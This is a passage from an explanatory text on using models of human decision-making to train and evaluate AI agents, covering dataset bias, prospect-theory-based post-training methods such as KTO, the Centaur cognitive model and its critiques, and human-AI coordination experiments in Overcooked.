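A network that has learned how people choose between gambles should also predict the choices of people in a different experiment. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*. They used the 2015 competition data, collected in laboratory sessions at two Israeli universities, and choices13k, collected from people working online. In both cases, they pretrained the networks on BEAST's predictions. The table gives the errors on problems held back from training.

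| Network | Error on laboratory choices | Error on online choices |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on laboratory choices | 0.0053 | 0.0277 |
| Fine-tuned on online choices | 0.0138 | 0.0100 |
| Fine-tuned on laboratory choices, with noise added | 0.0143 | 0.0153 |

The network fine-tuned on laboratory choices was off by about 7 percentage points when predicting laboratory choices and 17 when predicting online ones. More surprisingly, a network trained on the far larger online dataset didn't predict the laboratory choices well.

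Thomas and colleagues found a clue in problems where one gamble was plainly better, meaning it gave at least as good a chance of reaching any given payoff. In most of these problems, 84 to 100 per cent of laboratory participants chose the better gamble, compared with 62 to 97 per cent of online participants. Online choices were closer to an even split, as they would be if some participants were clicking at random.

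To test this explanation, the researchers added two kinds of noise to the laboratory network. They treated 27.6 per cent of online participants as guessing, and made the rest less consistent by multiplying the log-odds of their choices by 0.62. For example, if the laboratory network predicts that 95 per cent of people will choose the better gamble, the less consistent participants choose it 86 per cent of the time and the guessers half the time, which brings the overall figure down to 76 per cent. This correction, with only two adjustable numbers, removed more than half the gap between the laboratory network and the one fine-tuned on online choices.

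That is good evidence that noise explains much of the difference, although nobody observed the participants guessing. It also shows a weakness of training on group averages. If 76 per cent of people choose a gamble, the average doesn't show whether about a quarter of them preferred the other one or about half weren't paying attention and guessed. A robot trained on the online data might treat Ana as nearly indifferent between two dinners when she has a clear favourite.

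Theory can also fail to transfer when people get their information in a different form. Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, studied 1,000 choices between gambles described in words, without exact payoffs or probabilities. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o to predict the choices, which gave an error of 0.0121. Training it first on 20,000 numerical choices labelled by BEAST left the error almost unchanged at 0.0123. Adding about a thousand human choices between numerical gambles lowered it to 0.0110. The test set had only 100 problems, so these differences are uncertain, but the synthetic data did not appear to help. In the same researchers' tests on gambles described in numbers, a combination of BEAST and machine learning still did better than the language model. Ana rarely knows the exact probability that a sauce will curdle,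 so her choices are more like those between gambles described in words.

### Practising on simulated users

These networks predict choices, but a robot also has to act, and reinforcement learning would take more dinners than Ana will sit through. Engineers call this the *cold start* problem. *Using Cognitive Models to Train Warm Start Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the agent first learn a starting policy from a user simulated by a cognitive model, then continue learning with real people.

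One of their projects was a phone app that encourages people to go running but can send only a limited number of notifications. The researchers had a large record of runs, but it didn't show the circumstances in which people chose not to run, or what a notification would have changed. They filled those gaps with psychological theories of memory and decision-making. The resulting simulator let an agent practise choosing when to send a notification. This agent influenced behaviour more than agents that ignored the user's circumstances, but the researchers were still testing the method with real users.

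Their other example was a driving assistant that should step in only when the driver is distracted. Recording enough distracted driving would be dangerous and expensive, so the researchers planned to simulate the driver with ACT-R, a general model of human memory, attention and action. The simulation has to include human lapses, because the assistant would have nothing to learn from a driver who never looked away from the road.

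Zhang and colleagues warn that a simulator usually represents an average person. If Ana is unusual, a robot trained on the simulator starts with the wrong habits and has to unlearn them. Zhang and colleagues also warn that an agent trained this way can only be as good as the theory behind the simulator. The agent may also change the people it deals with, they point out, in which case the simulator needs a theory of how they change.

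*Instance-based learning* is a theory of how people choose when they learn the odds from experience, whereas prospect theory starts from stated probabilities. A person stores each experience as an *instance*, a memory of the situation, the action and the result. When a similar choice comes up, the person recalls past results and averages them, giving more weight to recent or frequent ones. In a simplified version, a memory t days old has a weight of 1/√t.

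Suppose the robot has made Ana's omelette three times. It did well 16 days ago and 4 days ago, earning 10 points each time, and burnt the omelette yesterday, earning 0. The weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so Ana expects:

(0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 × 0) / 1.75 ≈ 4.3 points

The plain average is 6.7. Sixteen days later, if the robot has made no more omelettes, the three memories have more similar weights and her expectation has risen to 6.2. A robot could learn to wait a while before offering another omelette by practising with this simulated Ana, but not with one whose preferences were fixed. BEAST also grew out of research on how people learn from feedback, and Plonsky and colleagues note that feedback changes people's choices even when they already know the exact odds.

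### Making a trading agent loss-averse

A simulated user's biases belong to the user. Designers can also put a bias into the agent itself by changing its reward. He (2026), in *Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making*, tried this with an agent that could buy, sell or hold a single asset. Its ordinary reward, r, was the change in the value of its cash and holdings. The loss-averse version multiplied every loss by λ:

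reward = r if r ≥ 0

reward = λ × r if r < 0

The study compared λ = 1, the standard agent, with values of 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. The hypothesis was that human-like biases would improve returns relative to risk. Multipliers of 1.5 and 2 brought no consistent improvement, and 2.5 and 3 made the results worse. Another change imitated overconfidence by making the agent explore less after a run of good results. No version made consistent profits.

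The market in this study makes the results hard to interpret. Its 200 daily prices came from a random walk, in which each day's change is independent of earlier changes and averages zero. No method of timing trades can earn a profit on average in such a market, so no bias could have helped the agent find one. A perfectly trained agent with λ = 2 would avoid the asset. If the price is equally likely to rise or fall by £1, holding one share has an average reward of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, while holding cash earns zero. It is also unclear whether the reported returns counted losses at their real size or after multiplication by λ. The multiplication alone would make the more loss-averse agents look worse.

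A better market would allow a fairer test, but the policy that is best under the undistorted reward is, by definition, the one that earns the most money on average, so multiplying the losses can't produce a policy that earns more. The distortion could still help an agent that learns imperfectly, or one whose owner wants to avoid risk as well as make money. In the second case, though, the designer could put the owner's actual attitude to risk into the reward, and the median of 2.25 from old experiments would be at best a rough guess at it.

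### Prospect theory in language-model training

Prospect theory has been more successful in *post-training*, which turns a language model that predicts text into an assistant. A common method, DPO, trains the model on pairs of answers in which a judge preferred one to the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed an alternative, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), that needs only a label of good or bad for each answer.

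KTO compares the model in training with a fixed copy, the *reference model*. The implied reward of an answer y to a prompt x measures how much more probable the answer has become:

r = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the probability the current model gives to the answer and π_ref is the probability the reference model gives to it. KTO then subtracts a reference point, z₀, an estimate of how far the current model has drifted overall (the KL divergence between the two models). The value of an answer is

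v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) for a good answer

v = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a bad one

and training makes these values as large as possible. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, β sets its steepness, and the two λs set how much good and bad answers count. The researchers used the S-curve because the original value function made training numerically unstable.

With β = 0.1 and z₀ = 0, raising r for a good answer from 0 to 10 increases σ from 0.50 to 0.73. Raising r from 20 to 30, or from −30 to −20, adds only 0.07. Good answers therefore have little effect on training if the model has already learned them or now gives them a very low probability. Some of the improbable ones may be bad answers that a judge labelled good by mistake.

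Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with DPO and with several versions of KTO. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training objective | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, good and bad answers count equally | 53.5 | 52.6 |
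| KTO, bad answers count twice as much | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, good answers count twice as much | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| KTO, straight line instead of the S-curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |

Standard KTO did much better than DPO, and the S-curve was essential. But standard KTO has no loss aversion, the bias prospect theory is best known for. Making bad answers count twice as much as good ones, which is close to the median loss aversion in humans, lowered both scores. The researchers found that it generally worked best to give good answers a total weight 1 to 1.5 times that of bad ones, though they suggest giving bad answers more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

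So these results give little support to the idea that a machine should weigh its own gains and losses as people do. In KTO, the curve sets how much the model learns from each human judgement, and a curve that flattens at both ends is useful when some judgements are wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this resistance to noise partly explains KTO's success. They also show that when judges disagree, KTO with equal weights favours the majority's answer. That should remove scattered mistakes but reinforce shared ones, as happens when a clone always takes its most likely action. KTO is still in use, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to train reasoning models to get facts right.

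Liu and colleagues added probability weighting, the half of prospect theory that KTO leaves out. They wanted to explain why *online* training, in which the model keeps writing new answers for scoring, works better than *offline* training on a fixed set of answers. They argue that people judge a model by what they think it is likely to write, and that they misjudge this likelihood in the same way they misjudge the odds in a gamble. Newly written answers match these distorted expectations more closely than old ones do. The researchers also proved that clipping, a common safeguard that limits how strongly training responds to large changes in a word's probability, is a special case of sampling with this distortion.

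The "humanline" method makes two changes to offline training. It updates the reference model regularly, so that the standard of comparison moves as the model improves, and it applies clipping earlier in the calculation. In instruction-following tests, online training of an 8-billion-parameter model produced win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of offline training. Humanline training on the same offline data matched the online win rates, and one version trained over six times faster than its online equivalent. On mathematics problems, a smaller model reached the same accuracy, about 59 per cent, even when it wrote new answers 64 times less often.

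The gains are large, but they don't show that the psychology is correct. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, which online methods already do for other reasons. Liu and colleagues assumed, but did not measure, that people misjudge the probability of text as they misjudge gambles, and they acknowledge that this may not hold. The method also failed to match online training when the offline answers were very improbable under the original model. Prospect theory led the researchers to a useful change in training, but the change might work for purely statistical reasons.

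### Are biases worth copying if they are sensible shortcuts?

The best argument for giving a machine human biases comes from resource rationality. Removing a bias might make decisions worse if the bias saves more time and attention than it wastes, as Ana's habit of always taking the same pan does.

Suppose Ana is heating oil and could leave it for a minute to set the table, which would save her effort worth 4 points. Leaving carries a 1 in 100 chance of a fire that would lose her 1,000 points, an average loss of 10 points, so she should stay. But she has no time to calculate this and can imagine only five ways the minute might go. If she imagines each outcome with its true probability, a fire comes to mind only about 5 per cent of the time. The other 95 per cent of the time she leaves the oil, for an average net loss of 6 points.

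Now suppose she always makes a fire one of the five. She behaves as if the risk were 1 in 5, an enormous exaggeration, but she makes the right choice and stays with the oil. The habit sometimes misleads her. If a fire would lose her only 300 points, she would gain 1 point on average by leaving the oil, but she stays anyway. That loss is smaller than the one the habit helps her avoid, so with only five things to imagine, Ana is better off with the bias.

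The robot can multiply 0.01 by 1,000, so it gets the right answer in both cases and gains nothing from exaggerating the danger. On this argument, Ana's bias is defensible because a more careful decision would take her more effort. That defence doesn't apply to the robot when it can make the careful decision with little computation.

We can test loss aversion in the same way. Suppose Ben's coin toss is available 100 times, with a win of £150 or a loss of £100 each time. Someone who considers each toss separately and refuses them all gives up an average of £2,500. Someone who accepts them all has less than a 2 per cent chance of losing money overall, which a computer can easily work out but a person would find hard to calculate. Caution makes sense if a run of early losses would leave Ana unable to pay the rent, but then the robot's reward should include a penalty for missing the rent. A general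 dislike of losses would also make the robot refuse tosses that put nothing important at risk.

Machines have limits too. A robot may have a few milliseconds to react, a small battery or very little data about Ana, and it needs shortcuts suited to those limits. KTO's S-curve may be one, since it works with unreliable labels. BEAST helped Bourgin and colleagues' network when human data was scarce, but was almost unnecessary when data was plentiful. A human shortcut might suit a machine, but designers would have to test it on the machine's task, because the shortcut's success in people depends on human limits.

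The robot still has to allow for Ana's biases, as it did when she started the rice late. If she is heating oil, it should expect her to stay beside the pan even when the risk is tiny, and plan to set the table itself.

Deciding what the robot should do when it chooses for Ana is harder. If she refuses a single coin toss because she can't work out the odds, the robot could help by accepting for her, but if she understands the odds and would hate to lose £100, accepting would go against her wishes. Her choice alone doesn't show which is true, as with the undersalted soup, and anyone inferring people's goals from biased choices faces the same difficulty.

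## General models of human choice and where they fail

Prospect theory and BEAST predict how people choose between gambles, and instance-based learning predicts how they learn from experience. An evening in Ana's kitchen involves both, along with memory, planning and guesses about what the robot will do next. To simulate it, designers would have to combine several theories or find one model that covers everything. The best-known attempt at a general model is Centaur, a language model that psychologists fine-tuned on the results of their experiments.

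### How Centaur was made

For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) first turned the records of 160 psychology experiments into text. The dataset, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Each transcript covers one person's whole session. In one experiment, people learned to sort shapes into two categories. Its transcripts give the instructions, then describe each shape the person saw, the key they pressed and the correct answer.

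The researchers then continued training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on the transcripts. Language models normally learn to predict every word of a text, but here the cross-entropy loss counted only the words that recorded a person's response, so predicting the instructions or the next shape did not reduce the loss. This is behavioural cloning, with the transcript so far as the situation and the key press as the action.

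The original 70 billion parameters stayed as they were. The researchers trained a small addition, an *adapter*, instead. Each layer of the network multiplies its input, X, by a large table of numbers, W, and the adapter adds a correction made from two much narrower tables:

output = XW + αXL₁L₂

Here α sets the strength of the correction. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it holds 64 million numbers. Centaur's adapters have a width, or *rank*, of 8, so L₁ and L₂ together would hold only 128,000. All the adapters added 0.15 per cent to the model's size, and training took about five days on one processor.

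### How well it predicts the next choice

Binz and colleagues held back the data from a tenth of the participants and tested how well Centaur predicted their choices. They measured this with the *negative log-likelihood*, the cross-entropy loss on new data, so a lower score is better.

Suppose Ana has two pans and picks the large one three evenings in a row. A model that gives this choice a probability of 0.6 every evening scores −ln 0.6 = 0.51, where lower is better. A model that gives it 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 scores (0.11 + 0.11 + 2.30) / 3 = 0.84. The second model did better on the first two evenings, but its large penalty on the third outweighs them. Its score is also worse than the 0.69 it would get by guessing, with a probability of 0.5 for each pan.

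The table compares Centaur with Llama before the extra training and with specialised cognitive models, including a version of prospect theory.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with three options, not two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

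A score of 0.44 means Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to what the person did, compared with 57 per cent for the cognitive models. It beat those models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them.

The comparison put the cognitive models at a disadvantage, though. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that psychologists usually fit such a model to each person separately. Here each model had to use the same parameter values for everyone, while Centaur could adjust to a person based on their earlier choices.

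### Predicting a choice and simulating a session

In these tests, Centaur predicted each choice from the person's actual behaviour up to that point, so its mistakes could not build up. Allie had the same advantage when predicting moves in recorded chess games. But a simulated Ana who cooks with the robot has to continue from her own earlier actions, and a model that predicts the real Ana well may not be able to do this.

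Namazova and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that only repeats the previous choice most of the time. Suppose Ana buys bread from one bakery for 50 days. Then its bread gets worse, and after a few days she switches to another bakery and stays there until day 100. A model that gives a 95 per cent probability to yesterday's bakery is wrong about only one day, and its negative log-likelihood is about 0.08, which is excellent. But if the model has to act as Ana, it switches about once every 20 days whether the bread is good or bad, because it has learned that she rarely switches but not why she does.

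Binz and colleagues ran Centaur on its own in a few tasks. One was the *horizon task*, in which people choose between two options with uncertain payoffs. The experimenter dictates the first four choices of each round, and the person then makes either one or six free choices. Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. It also explored uncertain options about as much as people did.

Namazova and colleagues tested whether Centaur reproduced the pattern that the task was designed to reveal. People are more willing to try an option they know less about when they have six free choices than when they have fewer, because they can use what they learn in the remaining choices. Centaur predicted people's choices in this task about as well as a specialised model did, but when it ran alone, it didn't reproduce this difference, and its choices didn't improve over the round as people's did.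 The two teams measured different things, and a similar total score can come from a different pattern of choices. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) later tested eight models on the same task, including Minitaur, an 8-billion-parameter version of Centaur. All eight reacted less than people did to having more choices ahead.

Namazova and colleagues ran another test similar to the bakery example. One option gave a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the odds swapped after 50 choices. Centaur was better than Llama at predicting choices in this task, but worse at adapting to the swap when it made its own choices. In some runs it never switched options. The choices it predicted came from a simple learning model, not from people, so the result is weak evidence of how closely Centaur matches human learners. It is still good evidence that a model can predict choices well but fail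 to adapt when making its own, especially since Centaur had trained on similar tasks.

Centaur did worse on a card-sorting test that was not in its training data. In this test, people have to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. A model with four adjustable parameters predicted people better than Centaur did and behaved more like them. Centaur stuck to old rules too long and abandoned correct ones too often. In Hou's version of the test, Minitaur was the best of seven openly available models at predicting people, but its score of 1.34 was only slightly better than the 1.39 expected from guessing among the four cards (lower is better). A model built for the task scored 0.84.

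The most extreme failure in Hou's tests was in a planning task where looking at information before choosing a route cost nothing. Minitaur and three other models stopped immediately every time, without looking at anything, and earned nothing. "Stop" was always the first option on the list, so the models may have favoured the first item. Even if the cause is that trivial, a robot practising with such a partner would learn to work with someone who never checks anything.

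### Does Centaur use the task or only past choices?

People's choices are often predictable from their earlier ones. Someone who has pressed the left key nine times will probably press it again, whatever the experiment is about. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. They found that it could outperform specialised models even without a description of the task, but did worse than those models on other tasks when it wasn't given past choices.

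Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on altered versions of the four tasks on which it had done best. When they removed the instructions, it still beat the specialised models on all four. When they removed everything except the choices, it beat them on two. When they replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time, it again beat the specialised models on all four, so it had largely ignored the order. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not really understand instructions.

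The misleading instruction to always answer "J" is the weakest part of this evidence. The rest of the transcript showed that people were plainly not doing this, so ignoring the instruction was a reasonable way to predict their choices. Centaur's predictions also became less accurate after each of these changes, so it was using at least some of the information Liu and Ding removed.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a much broader test. They trained smaller models on Psych-101 using Centaur's method, then removed information step by step in 27 experiments. Their measure was the share of a model's advantage over guessing that survived:

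R = (ln k − score after removal) / (ln k − score with the full text)

Here k is the number of options and the scores are negative log-likelihoods. With two options, random guessing gives a score of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If a model scores 0.49 with the full text and 0.53 without the instructions, R is 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8. The table gives averages over eight models.

| What the model could read | R |
|---|---|
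| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Past choices, with placeholders such as "a shape" or "some points" for the details | −0.12 |
| Past choices only | −0.26 |

In the last two cases, the models did worse than guessing even though they also had a minimal statement of the available answers. About three-quarters of the total loss came from hiding the details of what people saw and what results they got. Xie and Zhu's earlier finding that past choices are enough held for the two tasks on which they had shown it, but not in general.

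Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This barely changed the models' predictions in a task where people picked the odd one out of three unrelated objects and the order carried no information. It changed them a great deal in a task where each offer of money depended on the previous answer. A model that relied on the same sequential patterns in every task would not show this difference.

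This is a strong reply to the claim that such models ignore the task, but it has two weaknesses. Oh and Gobet tested smaller relatives of Centaur, not Centaur itself. The texts with placeholders were also unlike anything in the training data, and scores below chance suggest that this unfamiliarity partly explains the models' poor performance. A model trained from the start on past choices alone might do better.

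Both sides found that the model does only a little worse when the instructions are removed. This matters to a designer who wants to change how a simulated person behaves by describing a new situation. Suppose the robot's designers write that Ana's guest has a nut allergy. If the model relies mainly on what Ana has cooked before, the simulated Ana may keep adding peanuts.

*Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) raises the related objection that nothing in Centaur imposes the basic limits of a human mind, so simple changes to an experiment can produce wildly implausible behaviour. For example, a person can keep only a few items in mind at once, but a language model can read back over an entire session. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) add that matching people's choices is poor evidence of thinking as they do. They gave ordinary language models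 a description of one well-known learning task, without training them on human choices, and some matched people about as closely as Centaur did.

A simulated partner needs to act like a person, but it doesn't need to think like one. Designers can check how it acts only in situations where they have records of human behaviour, and in other situations a partner without human limits is more likely to act unlike a person.

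A model that explains its predictions would be easier to check. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) had a language model write out its reasoning before predicting people's choices between gambles, and rewarded it for accurate predictions. Its mean squared error was 0.0148, against 0.0155 for the same model trained by Centaur's method, a difference too small to be reliable. Both did worse than the specialised, readable model that Peterson and colleagues had built for such gambles, which had an error of 0.0113.

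### How large the model needs to be

A robot may need millions of practice sessions, and running a 70-billion-parameter model for each of Ana's actions would be slow and expensive. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models, from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, to find out whether a model needs to be that large.

Small models can predict the choices of new people in familiar experiments about as well as much larger ones. Training on human choices improved a model's score by 0.19 on average, while increasing its size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters added only another 0.02. With wider adapters, the 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the researchers' own reproduction of Centaur, which is more than a hundred times larger.

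Size mattered much more in 18 experiments that were not in the training data. The table shows the range of scores for the eight models that are easiest to compare.

| Test | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar experiments | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| New experiments | 0.79 | 1.03 |

The largest models were clearly the best on new experiments, and the benefit of size showed no sign of levelling off. Fine-tuning transferred less well than the familiar experiments suggested. On those experiments, all fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best language model that had not been trained on human choices, but only three did so on the new ones.

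More data of the same kind would probably not help much, since each doubling of participants brought a smaller improvement. Oh and Gobet suspect that more kinds of experiment would help more, but they could not test this because they kept all 160 experiments in every training set. That question matters more for the kitchen, because none of those experiments involves two people sharing a stove. A small model that does well on Psych-101 could therefore still imitate Ana poorly.

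### Why assistants are worse models of people

Designers could also skip the human choices and ask an ordinary chatbot to play Ana. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well this kind of model predicts people. They assembled Psych-201, a dataset of about 26 million responses from 208,000 people, and compared *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, with post-trained versions.

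The reported differences are in *Cohen's d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual values vary. Post-training made predictions of human behaviour worse by an average of 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. These effects are small, but they appeared in three model families and in nearly every direct comparison.

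The gap is also growing. In successive generations of Qwen, a family of Chinese open-weight models, the average effect of instruction training rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so the problem lies in the training that companies add afterwards.

Binz and colleagues found that the top choices of post-trained models matched people's answers less often than those of base models. Overconfidence alone, as in the example of Ana's pans, doesn't explain this, because it would leave the top choices unchanged. The researchers suggest that training for correct answers overwrites human shortcuts and biases that the base model had picked up from text. The effect was largest in tasks on reasoning and language, which fits this explanation.

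Describing a person to the model didn't solve the problem. When the researchers added details such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers, the effect on predictions of that individual ranged from −0.02 to 0.02. A prompt saying that Ana is 42 and rather cautious might change the model's behaviour without making it any more like Ana's.

Training on human choices did help Centaur, which predicted people better than its own base model by an average of 0.28 (standard error 0.10) on tasks that were not in its training data. Post-training can therefore make a model more or less human-like, depending on what it rewards. Oh and Gobet's less encouraging result on new experiments does not conflict with Centaur's improvement, because they compared small fine-tuned models with the best base model of any size they tested.

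### Training on patterns across a session

A model that predicts each choice well can still get the pattern of choices across a session wrong, as the bakery example shows. Designers could train on those patterns directly. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, using three tasks, including a game in which people draw repeatedly from four decks of cards with different risks. They measured habits such as how often a person repeats a choice, stays with a deck after winning or leaves it after losing.

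Their *process-level fine-tuning* adds a penalty to the usual loss on individual choices:

loss = loss on choices + λ Σ wₖ × ((fₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

For each habit k, fₖ is how strongly the model shows it over a simulated session, μₖ is the human average and σₖ is the standard deviation among people. The weights λ and wₖ set how much the penalty counts. Suppose people repeat their last choice 50 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A model that repeats its choice 80 per cent of the time gets a penalty of (30 / 20)² = 2.25 before weighting. Training then makes repetition less likely, even if each repeated choice looked plausible on its own.

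The table gives the average distance between the habits of models and people, again as Cohen's d.

| Model | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.65 |
| GPT-5 | 1.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.07 |
| Centaur | 0.44 |
| Models fine-tuned on individual choices in the same task | 0.40 |
| Models with process-level fine-tuning in the same task | 0.22 |

Training on human choices brought a model much closer to human habits, and the extra penalty roughly halved the remaining distance. But the models had learned the habits people show in one game, and the gain disappeared when the researchers tested the models on a different one. The distance was then 0.66 with process-level fine-tuning and 0.62 without it.

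The sessions also lasted no more than ten rounds each, so they give little idea of how far a model would drift over an entire evening. Because the penalty compares averages, a model can keep the penalty low even if its simulated people differ from one another less than real people do.

### Using these models as simulated people

Whether a flawed simulation of people is good enough depends on what it is for. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) used Centaur to search for theories of how people choose between two products with several ratings each. Language models proposed the theories and designed experiments to tell them apart, and Centaur simulated the choices of human participants. The best resulting theory had a mean squared error of 0.021 on ten experiments with real people, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for the two established theories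 the search started from.

Centaur only had to be accurate enough to show which of two theories was better. The task also suited Centaur because it resembled one in the training data, participants never learned whether they had chosen well, and each choice was independent of the others. Jagadish and colleagues recommend switching to human participants when the experiments move away from the training data or the theories become hard to tell apart.

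A robot learning to share a kitchen with Ana needs much more from a simulation of her. Each of her actions changes what happens next, she constantly sees the results, and the robot's experiments will lead her into situations nobody has recorded. Centaur has done worst in tasks with some of these features. It would be more reasonable to use it to predict which of two dinners Ana would prefer than to simulate her for a whole evening.

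Even so, a simulator trained on human behaviour can be much better than one that is only prompted to act human. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained chatbot assistants by reinforcement learning with different simulated users. One was a language model instructed to act like a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. The researchers then asked 283 people to compare the resulting assistants.

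The assistant that had practised with the role-playing model won 51 per cent of comparisons with the original, untrained assistant, so the practice made no measurable difference. The one that had practised with the fine-tuned simulator won 58 per cent. In automated tests, a larger user simulator improved the assistant only if the simulator had learned from human messages. The benefit was greatest in open-ended work such as creative writing and was not clear in mathematics or programming, where success depends less on how the user behaves.

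Role-playing models may be poor practice partners for agents because they are too easy to work with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulated users behaved more like one another than the people did, gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. An agent that practises only with them gets little chance to learn how to respond when a person is vague or annoyed.

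Designers can catch some of these problems before involving anyone like Ana. They can run the simulated person alone for whole sessions and check whether it changes its behaviour after a failure as people do. They can also test the agent with a simulator it wasn't trained with. When Suh and colleagues did this, the assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse with the fine-tuned simulator, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also did well with the role-playing ones. These results matched those with real people and cost much less to obtain.

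## Training an agent with a simulated human partner

A simulated Ana is useful only if practising with her teaches the robot to work with the real Ana. Researchers have mostly tested this in a cooking video game. They first trained agents with partners that had been trained to imitate human players, and later with partners trained without human data.

### Why mistakes cost more between partners

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used two small games to explain why self-play works well in competitive games but can fail when the players are on the same side. In both games, the agent assumes that the human will reply perfectly.

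In the competitive game, the agent picks a move that earns it 3 points against a perfect opponent, but the human makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, both players receive the same score. The agent picks the move that earns 8 points if the human replies correctly, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst result in the game. The agent expects perfect play in both games, but this harms it only in the cooperative game, where it scores 7 points less than it expected.

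An agent that knew how often its partner made this mistake could choose better. Suppose another move guarantees 6 points, and the partner replies correctly with probability q. Aiming for 8 then earns an average of

8q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 7q

which is more than 6 only if q is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. With a partner who is right half the time, aiming for 8 earns 4.5 on average, so the agent should take the 6.

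### Cloning a partner from about sixteen games

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, stand still or use whatever is in front of them.

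The researchers recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens. After removing incomplete and very poor games, they had 12 to 17 left for each kitchen. They divided these games into two groups and cloned a human player from each. One clone would be the agent's training partner and the other its test partner.

Because there were so few games, the clones received a list of 64 hand-picked facts about the kitchen, such as the distance to the nearest onion, instead of having to learn which facts mattered. They still sometimes repeated an action endlessly, for example by walking into each other, so a fixed rule made them act at random after three steps in the same place.

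The researchers then froze the training clone so that it stopped learning, and treated it as part of the agent's environment. This let reinforcement learning find a best response to the clone. In most kitchens, an agent that started with a competent clone learned to let the clone do all the work. The researchers therefore began by training the agent with a copy of itself in every kitchen except the one where neither player could make soup alone, and gradually replaced the copy with the clone.

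Self-play agents scored very well with each other but much worse with the test clone, and struggled even to match a clone playing in their place. The agent trained with a clone did much better, though not as well as one trained with the test clone itself. That gap is how much the training clone's inaccuracies lowered its score. Even the agent trained with the test clone scored less than two self-play agents together, because its partner still made human mistakes.

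Many of the self-play agents' failures came from rigid habits. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot, so they stood waiting for its soup while their partner filled the other one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually stuck to one direction and kept colliding with anyone coming the other way. The clone-trained agent used both pots. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it stuck to the shorter route when carrying a plate to collect soup, but tended to follow its partner's choice of route when carrying onions.

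### How the agents did with real people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The table compares the clone-trained agent with agents trained by self-play or in a group of three.

| Kitchen | What makes it difficult | Clone-trained agent with people |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Players easily block each other | Better than both rivals |
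| Asymmetric Advantages | Each player is better placed for different jobs | Better from one starting position, but left most of the hard work to its partner from the other |
| Coordination Ring | Players collide unless they go round the same way | Better than both rivals |
| Forced Coordination | Neither player can make soup alone | About level with the better rival |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter beats carrying them round | About level with the better rival |

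The clones imitated people poorly in the last two kitchens, which probably explains why training with them helped less there. In some of the other cases, the agent paired with a person outscored a pair of people.

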